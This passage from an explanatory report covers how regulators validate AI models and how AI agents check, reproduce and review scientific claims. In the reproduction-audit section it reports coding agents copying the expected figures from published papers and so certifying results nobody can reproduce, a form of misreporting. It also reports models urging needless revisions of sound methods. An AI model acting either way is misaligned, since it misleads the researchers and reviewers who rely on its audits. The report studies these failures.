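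Whether a simulation counts as "validated" depends on what it will be used for. Suppose a company simulates the stresses in a new hip implant. A rough model is good enough if the company uses it to choose which of three prototypes to build first, and then tests the real implant in a machine until it breaks. If the same simulation replaces the machine test, the company needs much stronger evidence that it is accurate, because an error could leave patients with broken implants.

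In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed applying this idea to AI. Its draft advice to drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), takes the question, the context of use and the assessment of risk from V&V 40. The FDA notes that engineers wrote that standard for physics-based models. Engineers can partly check such a model through its equations, but a classifier trained on patient records has no equations for how a disease works. Its credibility depends almost entirely on data, and most of the FDA's detailed advice is about how companies collect, divide and describe that data.

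### The FDA's seven steps

The draft applies when a company uses an AI model to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for a regulatory decision. The company works through seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model will do, and what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines model influence (how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong answer could do).
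4. Write a plan for establishing that the model is credible, with stricter criteria for riskier models.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

Model risk therefore depends on the situation as well as the software. One of the FDA's two examples is a system that inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check that it contains the right volume. Badly filled vials could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But the manufacturer also uses another method to measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low. The FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

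### A model that sends trial patients home

The FDA's other example is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours of monitoring after dosing. The company wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from personal characteristics and laboratory results, so that those at low risk can go home. The decision would rest on the model alone, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the decision consequence is also high, and so is the model risk.

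The FDA ends its example there because the right evidence depends on the details of each drug. Invented numbers can show what the remaining steps might involve. Suppose the company builds its model on earlier trials and plans to test it on a separate trial of 500 participants, ten of whom had the reaction. The model rates 300 of the participants as low risk, and all ten reactions were among the other 200.

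Even if none of the 300 people a model labels low-risk has a reaction, the true rate among low-risk participants could still be as high as 1.2%. Likewise, a model that catches ten reactions out of ten could have a true miss rate of up to 31%. Overall accuracy would be useless here, because a rule that sent everyone home as low-risk would be correct for 98% of participants. The FDA lists several measures companies can use, including the proportion of real cases a model catches, and wants a confidence interval with each.

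The company must also explain how it kept the test data independent of the training and tuning data, and justify any overlap. The FDA suggests taking the test data from a different trial or health system, which would prevent the repeat-patient leak in the imaginary hospital's diabetes classifier.

To show that fewer than one in 1,000 low-risk participants would have the reaction, the company would need to observe about 3,700 of them without a case, far more than most trials enrol. So at step 7 it may have to conclude that the model is not yet credible enough. The FDA says the company can then add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more rigorously, use more development data, introduce safety controls, or try a different type of model. It can also revise or abandon the context of use.

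For example, the company could keep everyone in hospital for six hours and then do a blood test before sending the low-risk group home. If the test caught 80% of the reactions the model missed, the worst plausible rate among those sent home would fall from 1.2% to about 0.24%. A wrong decision would be as dangerous as before, but the decision would depend less on the model, so the risk might drop from high to medium. If doctors could overrule the model, the FDA would expect the company to test the doctors and the model together, because doctors who approved every recommendation would add no protection.

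The FDA also warns that a model's performance can change when new patients differ from those in the training data. In this example, the company might not notice such a change. Staff in the earlier trials watched everyone for 24 hours, but once low-risk participants go home, some milder reactions may go unrecorded, which would make the model look safer than it is. The company could avoid this by keeping a small random share of the low-risk group in hospital.

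### The status of the rules in America and Europe

The FDA's seven steps are still a draft. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, and companies may use another approach if it meets the legal requirements. The comment period closed in April 2025 (Henderson, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). At a conference in June 2026, the FDA's Anindita Saha said the agency had received over 1,400 comments and was working to finalise the text (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*). The FDA's list of new guidance for 2026 has entries up to 20 October but no final version (*Newly Added Guidance Documents*). Anyone searching for it later may need a different term, because the FDA now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order (FDA, 2026).

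A guideline for more traditional models is further along. The FDA listed M15, *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*, as final on 3 June 2026. It was produced by the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. Model-informed development uses mathematical models, for example of how fast the body clears a drug, to choose doses and plan trials. Companies that use AI for the same purposes can discuss their plans with the FDA through its existing programme for model-informed development.

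On 14 January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), jointly published ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in-drug development*, their main themes include risk-based oversight, sound data governance, expertise from several disciplines and continuous monitoring of performance. The law firm McGuireWoods points out that the principles are not formal guidance. White & Case's *New bilateral AI collaboration between the EMA and FDA* describes the work as a first step towards common global standards.

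According to Ropes & Gray's *Black boxes, white coats and red tape* (2026), the principles call for risk-based assessments of complete systems. For an AI agent, that would presumably mean testing the language model together with its instructions, its tools and the people who supervise it, rather than relying on the model's score alone.

The FDA's draft excludes drug discovery, whereas the EMA's own framework does not, according to Henderson. Lawyers describe the scope of the agencies' joint principles differently. Mondaq's *EMA and FDA align on good AI practice in drug development* says they apply from early research onwards, while McGuireWoods lists only the nonclinical, clinical, manufacturing and post-marketing phases.

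### Approval for one purpose

Regulators can also qualify a tool, which means accepting it for a stated purpose so that companies don't have to justify it from scratch in every application. The EMA and the FDA have both qualified AIM-NASH, software that reads liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a fatty liver disease. Pathologists remain responsible for the final interpretation, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor.

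This restriction reduces the model's influence only if the pathologists use their own judgement. If the software overstated the scarring in 10% of biopsies and pathologists corrected half of those mistakes, 5% of the final readings would be wrong. If they accepted whatever the software reported, 10% would be wrong, the same as if it had decided alone. The FDA's draft implies that the important comparison is between pathologists who use the software and a reference reading, such as the agreed verdict of several experts who don't. The FDA also asks for a summary of how good the reference method is. Experts can disagree about a biopsy, so even a flawless tool would not match them every time.

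The FDA takes a similar approach to alternatives to animal testing, such as cell tests, organ chips and computer models. In September 2026 it issued a rule that replaces many references to animal studies in its regulations with the broader term "nonclinical", which covers computer modelling. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* explains that the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the FDA receives significant objections. In a March 2026 draft, the agency asks what decision a method will support, how closely it reflects the relevant human biology, how reliable and reproducible it is, and whether it performs well enough for its role. A method doesn't always need formal validation, and it may count as one piece of evidence among several.

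The FDA has also published a database of cases in which it considered such methods, but warns that inclusion does not mean general approval. A computer model that helped show one drug was safe for the liver may be no use for judging a different type of drug, or a drug's effects on the heart.

### Complaints that the rules are vague or slow

Saha acknowledged in June that drug companies want practical examples from the FDA, according to Eglovitch's earlier report from the same conference. The draft's two examples both end at step 3, just before a company must decide how many test patients are enough. The draft gives no numerical thresholds because the FDA thinks suitable evidence varies too much between programmes. The agency therefore encourages companies to discuss their plans with it early.

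The FDA has plenty of experience to draw on. Saha said it had received over 1,000 drug and biologic submissions with AI elements, up from one in 2016. When asked whether the agency would publish information about them, she said that some of it was confidential and that the FDA was working out how best to share the rest. Confidentiality justifies withholding a company's data, but the FDA could still work an invented example through all seven steps.

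Companies and academics also want the FDA to set out the aims of a separate proposed AI pilot programme for early-phase clinical trials and the metrics by which it will be judged, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

Changes of leadership may partly explain the delays. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have all left. Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the draft, said it was now unclear who was leading the agency's AI work overall. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, says AI remains a top priority. Henderson advises companies to follow the draft's logic without waiting for a final text. The thousand submissions show that companies will use AI without final guidance, but they don't know exactly what evidence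 will satisfy reviewers.

Another complaint is that the rules suit models that don't change. Medical device makers can agree with the FDA in advance on which updates to an AI model won't need a new submission. Henderson notes that drug companies have no formal equivalent. The gap is narrower in manufacturing, where the draft refers companies to existing tools for agreeing in advance on how they will handle model changes.

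### Applying the approach to scientific discoveries

The graded approach would be useful well beyond medicine. Suppose an AI agent analyses old data and reports that a certain drug reduces liver scarring. How much evidence the report needs depends on what someone plans to do with it. These ratings are illustrative:

| Decision based on the agent's report | Other evidence | Harm if the report is wrong | Model risk |
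|---|---|---|---|
| Test the drug on liver tissue | The test itself will follow | A few wasted weeks | Low |
| Start a first trial in patients | Tissue, animal and safety tests | Patients could be hurt | Medium |
| Prescribe the drug | None | Many patients could be hurt or go untreated | High |

The same scale can be used for negative findings. A report that no drug of this type can work, like the premature claim from one of the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested, can carry a high risk because later experiments may never reveal the mistake.

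The FDA has a good reason to leave discovery out of its draft. A drug based on a wrong idea must pass laboratory tests and clinical trials before it can harm many patients, and the developer pays for most of the failures. A claim about a gene, a material or the causes of civil war may never be tested comparably, so researchers in those fields can't rely on later testing to catch errors.

Parts of the framework are hard to apply to agents. The FDA usually assesses locked data and the output a model produced at one point in time. An agent may write a new script for every question, and the company that supplies its language model may replace the model within months. A laboratory can freeze one script and take it through all seven steps, but documenting how the agent arrived at that script will be harder. The draft describes tuning as a comparison of a small number of trained models, whereas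 Shin's agent ran 661 experiments to find a forecasting method. In the draft, the FDA also asks companies to specify the data behind any pre-trained model they use, and most laboratories that rent a commercial language model couldn't do this. That matters less if the language model only wrote the script, whose accuracy the laboratory can measure on new data, than if the model itself labels the texts or images being studied.

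The seven steps also begin with a question, but agents often begin with data. Anthropic's scientists asked for interesting enzymes, so they had nothing specific to rate for influence or consequence until the agents found something. Researchers can write the question down afterwards, but they then need new data to answer it.

Nobody could write a separate plan for each of 5,000 findings, but a laboratory could assess them as a group. If it tested 100 chosen at random and 80 held up, the success rate for the whole group would probably be between 71% and 87%. That might justify using any of the findings to plan an experiment, but not to treat a patient, because the laboratory would not know which of the untested findings were wrong.

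Drug regulation also depends on having someone to hold responsible. A company applies for approval, and the FDA can ask for its records during an inspection. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) describes the legal safeguard for AI-generated evidence as review by a qualified person who can independently assess whether it is accurate and complete. A scientist might do that properly for five findings a year, but someone who signs off thousands will mostly approve reports without checking them properly, including reports with undetected errors. Science has few inspectors, but journals and funders could require a named person to state what each AI-produced claim is good enough to be used for, and to keep an audit trail that an outsider can examine.

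That statement would need to stay attached to the claim, because databases can mislead their users, as the Materials Project's "theoretical" label did. If an agent publishes a hunch that is good enough to justify one cheap experiment, another agent may read it a week later as established fact. A database could store each claim's context of use in machine-readable form and withhold the claim from riskier uses.

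## How well AI systems check scientific claims

Nobody can properly review thousands of AI-produced findings a year, so researchers have started using AI systems to check them. A system can read a paper and look for mistakes, rerun the paper's code, or check a formal proof. None of these is the same as testing the claim. The Muchlinski civil-war analysis used leaked data and supported a wrong claim, but an agent that reran it would probably have got the published score of 0.94 again because it would have used the same data.

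### Finding errors in papers

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No language model they tested found more than about 21% of the errors. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) still gives 21% as the level of current AI, although SPOT's results come from models of 2025 or earlier.

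Newer models have done far better on a different test. In 2008, researchers sent 607 reviewers reports of clinical trials containing deliberate errors, such as a faulty method of assigning patients at random. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a 2026 preprint in which a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models the same task. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and the weakest model found more than half. Because the models might have memorised the old manuscripts, the team also tested them on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The best score on these trials was 99%.

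The comparison with people is unfair, as the team acknowledges. Nobody had told the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one bad enough to reject the paper. The models can also apply reporting standards that were less common in 2008. The jump from 21% to 96% is hard to interpret too, because the planted errors in clinical trials break well-known rules, whereas authors and reviewers had missed SPOT's errors, which came from many kinds of paper. Running the same models on both tests would show how much of the difference comes from better models.

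The models also reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted any. If one manuscript in ten had a particular flaw, and a model caught it 96% of the time, only 27% to 43% of its reports of that flaw would be correct. However, some of the faults reported where none had been planted may have been real. The models criticised unaltered trials from leading medical journals, most often because the conclusions went further than the results.

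False alarms may be a more common problem than false reassurance. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) asked models to review excerpts from methods sections. The models almost never approved a flawed excerpt just because the user sounded confident, but they often recommended revising sound ones. How often they did this varied by company and between a company's consumer product and its programming interface. An author who followed all this advice could replace a correct method with a worse one.

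A checker's false alarms also affect any count of errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on GPT-5 to find mistakes in published AI papers. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, the average number of objective errors, such as wrong formulas and calculations, that it found per NeurIPS conference paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The rise is more informative than either number, provided that the checker was equally reliable on old and new papers. Longer papers would contain more errors even if they were written just as carefully. A wrong formula may also be a typo that affects no result.

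Authors may be the best users of AI checkers, since they can quickly tell whether a reported error is real. Qazinform reports that in a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 35% said a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments.

These checkers read only the text, as did the AI reviewer that passed most of the selective immigration analyses. Other systems also work with the code.

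### Re-running published work

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked for 221 specific results. They removed details that would identify the papers.

| | Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Results reproduced | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every result reproduced | 78.0% | 35.8% |
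| Tasks with no answer because the code would not run | 0% | 17.8% |

Codex often failed because a software package was missing or a file path existed only on the original author's computer. Claude Code repaired all these faults. In 2024, the best agent solved only 19% of the hardest tasks in a similar test, so agents have improved quickly.

These percentages measure the agents' performance, not the reliability of social science, because Alizadeh and colleagues used only results that came out the same when people ran the code three times, plus ten that nobody could reproduce because data or code were missing. Both agents correctly identified all ten as impossible. But when the researchers supplied the published papers, Claude Code was right about these tasks only 63.3% of the time, and Codex 90%. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. An audit by such an agent could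 therefore certify a result that nobody can reproduce. Hiding the published figures until the agent has submitted its own would prevent this, much as withholding test data keeps a model from learning the answers.

Even without cheating, an AI system can match a published result by luck. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an attempt by AI agents to reproduce a distance that astronomers had published as about 2.70 kiloparsecs. Twelve reasonable versions of the analysis gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53, and one matched. Twelve answers scattered at random over that range would have had a roughly even chance of including at least one within 0.05 of the published figure. The correction that produced the match was in the original paper, but the agents didn't recognise its importance until they saw its effect. In 11 of 13 *Nature*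 papers, the researchers who ran this test found ambiguities that prevented them from working out a single correct procedure.

An agent's score also partly depends on which claims it chooses to check. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had an agent turn each paper into a list of targets and then try to match them. In twelve runs on four papers, it matched all 158 targets, but repeated runs on the same paper produced different lists.

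Agents can find problems in code without running it. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' findings with complaints that people had posted about the code of 1,149 machine-learning papers. For about 90% of the papers, agents that only read the code raised a problem related to one of those complaints, though they often failed to locate it precisely. An agent that lists enough possible faults will also match some complaints by chance.

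Testing a claim about the world requires new data. Roger Pielke, who studies the cost of hurricanes, used Claude Code to repeat the analysis in a 1999 paper in which he and a colleague linked American hurricane damage to a temperature cycle in the Pacific. The agent confirmed the published pattern for 1925 to 1997, which shows that other people can follow the method. Pielke then applied the method to the 28 hurricane seasons since, and the pattern held. The later seasons are better evidence about hurricanes, because nobody in 1999 could have adjusted the analysis to fit them.

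### Audits of conference papers

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. An automated judge rated at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and at least one as falsified or disputed in 23%.

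Some of the reported errors were real. One paper contained a wrong theorem, and in another the formula in the text did not match the one in the code. Scott's *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review* describes a faulty proof in a paper whose reviewer had admitted not checking all the proofs carefully. But many claims remained unsettled because files were missing or participants had run the experiments on a small scale, and later checks showed that some of the reported errors were not errors.

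For 242 papers, separate teams got conflicting results. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the contest's runner-up, went through the records and found 405 claims that the judge, a language model called GLM-5.2, had marked as verified in one team's report and falsified in another's. In one case, a theorem covered values up to and including 2/3. One team tested exactly 2/3 and found that the theorem failed. Another tested four smaller values, dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence, and reported success. The judge accepted both reports because it assessed each on its own evidence. If the calculation at 2/3 is correct, the theorem as stated is false, even if it holds at smaller values.

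The contest's scoring may also have affected the results. Under Hugging Face's (2026) rules, a full falsification earned the same two points as a full reproduction. This gave participants no reason to favour the authors, but a mistaken falsification could also earn two points if the judge accepted it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the organisers withdrew one accusation after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

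A separate audit by SAI Labs covered 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks. Of these, 92 contained at least five claims that SAI's agents could test. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of the 92 papers, according to Qazinform. Those figures don't show how many of the failures were the authors' fault.

Dong and colleagues addressed that question at another conference, STAI-X 2026. Authors filled in a checklist saying how to reproduce each table and figure and what might prevent it. An agent then checked 133 results from 36 papers, and 85 of the checks failed. In 68 of those failures (80%), the agent judged that the authors had nothing to fix, for example because they could not release private data. Three of the 48 successful checks still revealed something that needed explaining or fixing. After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues about ten papers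 with their authors and eventually closed all of them, though some results remained unreproduced.

The checklists helped the agent avoid false accusations, but they also influenced what it ran and whether it requested changes. These decisions changed when the researchers repeated the audits with blank checklists. A dishonest author could declare in the checklist that an inconvenient result is too expensive to rerun.

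### The audit of Saez and Zucman

The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that wealth in the United States has become more concentrated, and use those estimates to argue for higher taxes on the rich. In 2026, six days before Californians voted on a tax on billionaires, the economist Tyler Cowen publicised an anonymous audit, made with AI tools, of 138 of Saez and Zucman's papers. According to Pielke, it listed 53 "major defects" and 94 "major contested choices". It concluded that the direction of the main results generally holds up but that the headline figures often don't. Zucman called it an "AI hit job".

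The audit's timing does not affect whether the defects are real. The auditors' failure to publish their code or data is a greater weakness, because nobody can rerun their work. Pielke argues that replications must be replicable too. Almost two-thirds of the listed problems are also contested choices that other economists may consider correct.

The audit also lacked a comparison group, so readers can't tell whether finding about one serious problem per paper is unusual. The same tools might find as many in papers by economists who oppose a wealth tax. If the auditors released their code, economists could at least determine whether each of the 53 alleged defects is real.

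### Formal proof

Mathematics offers a more reliable kind of automated check. In Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a mathematician writes a theorem as an exact statement and a proof as a series of logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. How plausible or well written an argument is doesn't affect the result, so a model can't use confident prose to make a false step pass. If someone leaves a gap or adds an extra assumption, Lean can list it.

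People still have to check that the formal statement expresses what they meant. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. One correct way to write this is that for every number $n$ there is a prime $p$ greater than $n$ such that $p + 2$ is also prime. If someone leaves out "greater than $n$", the statement becomes trivial, because $p = 3$ always works. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and someone careless could announce it as the solution to a famous problem. In advanced mathematics, the mistake may be harder to spot because it can be in one of the many definitions a statement depends on.

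OpenAI's October release of claimed solutions to open problems contained 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician checking a manuscript with a Lean proof can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, but if there is no Lean proof, someone has to read the whole argument, as First Proof's referees did.

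A correct proof may still not be original, and Lean doesn't check whether a proof cites earlier work. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra use ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade, but has since changed that wording. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University argues that the company in effect plagiarised his research.

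### Do stricter checks lead to better discoveries?

Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, preregistered a test of the common assumption that stricter checking improves the results of automated research. A small language model proposed rules for two tasks, scheduling factory jobs and deciding how much of their computing work vehicles should pass to roadside equipment. In each session, the model proposed 20 rules, and the researchers generated 20 random rules for comparison.

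They then applied three levels of checking to the same proposals. The weak check screened them minimally, the standard check applied all the task's constraints, and the strict check added a stress test. At each level, they took the rule with the best training score among those that passed and tested it once on new data. The table shows how much better the model's chosen rule did than the random one, on a different scale for each task. To confirm that the checks differed, the researchers also ran them on 429 artificial rules.

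| Check | Scheduling: artificial rules rejected | Scheduling: lead over random | Vehicles: artificial rules rejected | Vehicles: lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% | 0.28 | 34.8% | 0.10 |
| Standard | 1.7% | 0.28 | 35.5% | 0.10 |
| Strict | 10.9% | 0.38 | 36.1% | 0.06 |

The increase in the scheduling task could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). In the vehicle task, the lead shrank under the strict check. In one session, the stress test rejected a rule that would have scored 0.524 on the new data, and its replacement scored zero. Adding the random rules to the model's own proposals significantly improved results in the scheduling task but did not help in the vehicle task.

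The experiment is limited by its model, which has about half a billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. The weak and standard checks also picked the same rule in 199 of 200 sessions, so the experiment could hardly show a difference between them. In *AIRA2*, Meta's coding agents did get better results when the team gave them a fairer way to score solutions.

Chen and colleagues measured the quality of the best rule, but readers of scientific papers also need to know how many published claims are false. Stricter checking can greatly reduce that number even if the hypotheses are no better, as the lower false-positive rate did in the earlier example of 10,000 hypotheses.

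### Checkers that share the author's blind spots

Suppose an AI scientist system's papers contain 100 errors. A checker that catches 80% of errors of every kind will leave 20. But if the checker shares the misconceptions of the model that wrote the papers and can't recognise 50 of the errors, it will catch 80% of the other 50 and leave 60. A second checker with the same misconceptions would reduce that to 52, and adding more of them could never bring it below 50.

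People presumably wrote most of the reports in the clinical-trial test, so the 96% might not hold when a model checks a paper that it or a similar model wrote. Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, which is a reason to expect a lower figure.

Preferences that AI systems share can also distort evaluations of AI reviewers. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared AI reviews of papers with reviews by paid experts. According to Pielke, an AI judge preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs. Former journal editors who did not know which review was which preferred the AI's in 26 of 30 cases. The editors' preference is better evidence because they don't share the models' training, but it doesn't measure how many real errors the reviews found.

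A checker is most useful when it draws on information that the author did not have or did not use. Qazinform reports that Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, had an AI model whose boiling points for certain molecules kept differing from those in a standard reference database. He assumed that the model was wrong, then checked the original publications and found that the mistakes were in the database. The mismatches showed him where to look, but he needed the original measurements to find out which was right.

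## Whether checking will limit the pace of AI-run science

One chemist can check a few boiling points against the original publications. If AI agents raised the same sort of question about thousands of molecules a week, most of the questions would have to wait. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright of Imperial College London argues that much of science is heading this way. The argument has four steps:

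1. AI makes scientific claims cheap to produce.
2. Checking them is still slow and expensive.
3. A claim that nobody has checked is worth little.
4. The speed of checking therefore sets the speed of science.

### Claims in a queue

Suppose a research institute receives 1,000 claims a month. Its verification capacity, the number of claims its people, laboratories and software can properly check, is 100 a month. The backlog grows by 900 a month and reaches 10,800 after a year. If the institute checks claims in order of arrival, the newest one will wait nine years. Receiving 2,000 claims a month would lengthen the wait without increasing the number checked.

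You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, write the same idea as a formula. If $R$ claims arrive per month, each check costs $C$ hours and the institute has $B$ hours for checking, the pressure on it is

$$\Lambda = \frac{R\,C}{B},$$

and the chance that a given claim gets a check is $1/\Lambda$, or 1 if $\Lambda$ is below 1. With 1,000 claims, 10 hours per check and 1,000 hours available, $\Lambda$ is 10 and the chance is 10%. You and colleagues also divide the cost of a check by how decisive it is, so a 10-hour check that settles only half the question counts as 20 hours.

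The institute doesn't have to choose claims at random. Suppose 10% of them are true and it has a ranking that places a true claim above a false one 86% of the time. (In this invented example, the ranking scores of true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, 1.5 standard deviations apart.)

| What the institute does each month | Claims checked | True claims found |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 100 of 1,000 at random | 100 | 10 |
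| Checks the 100 highest-ranked | 100 | 47 |
| Also doubles its output, at the same quality | 100 | 61 |
| Adds 1,000 claims of which only 1% are true | 100 | 40 |
| Keeps 1,000 claims and doubles its checking | 200 | 67 |

Ranking the claims helps far more than doubling their number. Adding poor claims does harm because some rank highly by luck and displace better ones.

If the ranking put the true claim first only 60% of the time, the institute would find 17 true claims instead of 47. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) cites a test on published hypotheses in which even the better of two automated ranking methods was far from reliable.

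You and colleagues also argue that rarer checks weaken the incentive to do careful work. Suppose the first hour of careful work on a study earns a researcher 10 points of career credit, and later hours earn less. An hour of polishing earns 12 points, but only if nobody checks the study. If half of all studies get a check, polishing earns 6 points on average, and the researcher does better by doing some careful work. If one in ten gets a check, polishing earns 10.8, and the researcher does best by doing no careful work. Their model leaves out researchers' wish to be right and any penalty for failing a check. With one in ten studies checked, a 20-point penalty would cut the average credit for polishing to 8.8, so heavier penalties can partly make up for rarer checks.

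### How fast the number of claims is growing

AI systems can produce papers quickly and cheaply. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Auto-Research* that The AI Scientist wrote papers for roughly $15 each, and that another system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Good papers may cost much more. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents 200 times as much to spend per question, and reviewers still rejected both of the resulting papers.

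The journal *Organization Science* compared its submissions from 2022 and most of 2023 with those from the following two years and found a 42% increase (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *More Versus Better*). The researchers ran the abstracts through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and concluded that AI-written text accounted for nearly all of the increase.

| Estimated AI share of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
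|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors' first look takes little effort, and it stopped most of the heavily AI-written papers before they reached a reviewer. The difference in decisions may reflect who uses AI more than what AI does to a paper, because the effect of AI writing was no longer statistically significant when Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same authors. Pangram also can't detect whether AI ran the analysis, so the figures describe AI-written prose, which is only loosely related to AI-run science.

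Quick screening may also stop working. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of the preprint server arXiv, says that moderators often can't recognise poor AI-generated papers from the abstract, or even by skimming the text (quoted in *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026)).

Growth has been faster in machine learning. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions to its main conference this year, while Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics* gives 12,107 for 2025 and 9,653 for 2024. The true increase since 2025 may be smaller, because the 2025 figure leaves out papers rejected without review, according to an official email quoted in *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming!*, and the 2026 figure may include them. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, complain that some authors submit many small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI makes the problem worse.

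ICML accepted about 27% of papers in both years, so the number it accepted doubled too, from 3,260 to 6,552. The conference has a fixed date and every paper gets a decision, so peer review did not form a queue like the imaginary institute's. Many authors must review in return for submitting, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of papers. The strain may instead appear as shallower reviews. Su and Su say in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. ICML also rejected about 500 papers after catching roughly that many reviewers breaking a ban on AI use, according to *AI's latest casualty*.

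### The estimate of a gap 250 to 30,000 times wider

The most dramatic forecast comes from *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), a paper in ICML's July 2026 proceedings. Mo starts from data collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, on the length of the longest tasks agents can complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months, and then about every four months in 2024 and 2025. At those rates, it would double roughly 8 to 15 times in five years. Mo writes that if human checking stays constant, the gap between scientific output and people's ability to check it could grow over that period by a factor of $2^8$ to $2^{15}$, or about 250 to 30,000.

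An agent that can work for sixteen hours instead of one may produce one larger study instead of sixteen small ones. The number of claims depends more on how many agents people run and what each one costs, so it could grow more slowly than task length or much faster. Mo's rates imply that task length grows by a factor of 3.3 to 8 each year. Submissions to ICML at most doubled in a year, though agents also produce a lot of work that nobody submits.

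The assumption that checking capacity stays constant matters even more. If claims double every $a$ months and checking capacity doubles every $b$ months, the ratio of claims to checking capacity grows by a factor of $2^{60/a - 60/b}$ over five years.

| | Checking never grows | Checking doubles every 12 months | Checking doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims double every 4 months | 32,768 | 1,024 | 32 |
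| Claims double every 7 months | 380 | 12 | 0.4 |

Depending on which plausible-looking inputs one chooses, the gap could become 32,768 times wider or shrink by more than half. Nobody has measured how fast checking capacity is growing, so the forecast mainly shows what would happen if that capacity did not grow.

AI is already changing human checking. *More Versus Better, Part III*, an essay by the AI task force of *Organization Science*, reports that more than 30% of the journal's reviews show some AI involvement. That doesn't necessarily mean more checking, because Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-written reviews focus more on theory and less on data. Gartenberg and colleagues, who are editors themselves, also write that "the humans are getting tired", and checking capacity could even fall if volunteers stop reviewing.

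### What one check costs in different fields

Checking is not equally slow everywhere. The times in this table are rough.

| Field | What settles a claim | Time for one check | What limits the number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A formal proof, or experts reading an ordinary one | Minutes by software, up to months by hand | Experts who can judge the statement |
| Software and algorithms | Running the program on good tests | Seconds to days | Computing power, and tests that resemble real use |
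| Chemistry and materials | Making the substance and measuring it | Days to weeks | Instruments, and people who can read unclear results |
| Cell biology | Treating cells and measuring the response | Days to months | Trained staff and realistic cells |
| Clinical medicine | A randomised trial | Months to many years | Volunteers, money and the course of the disease |

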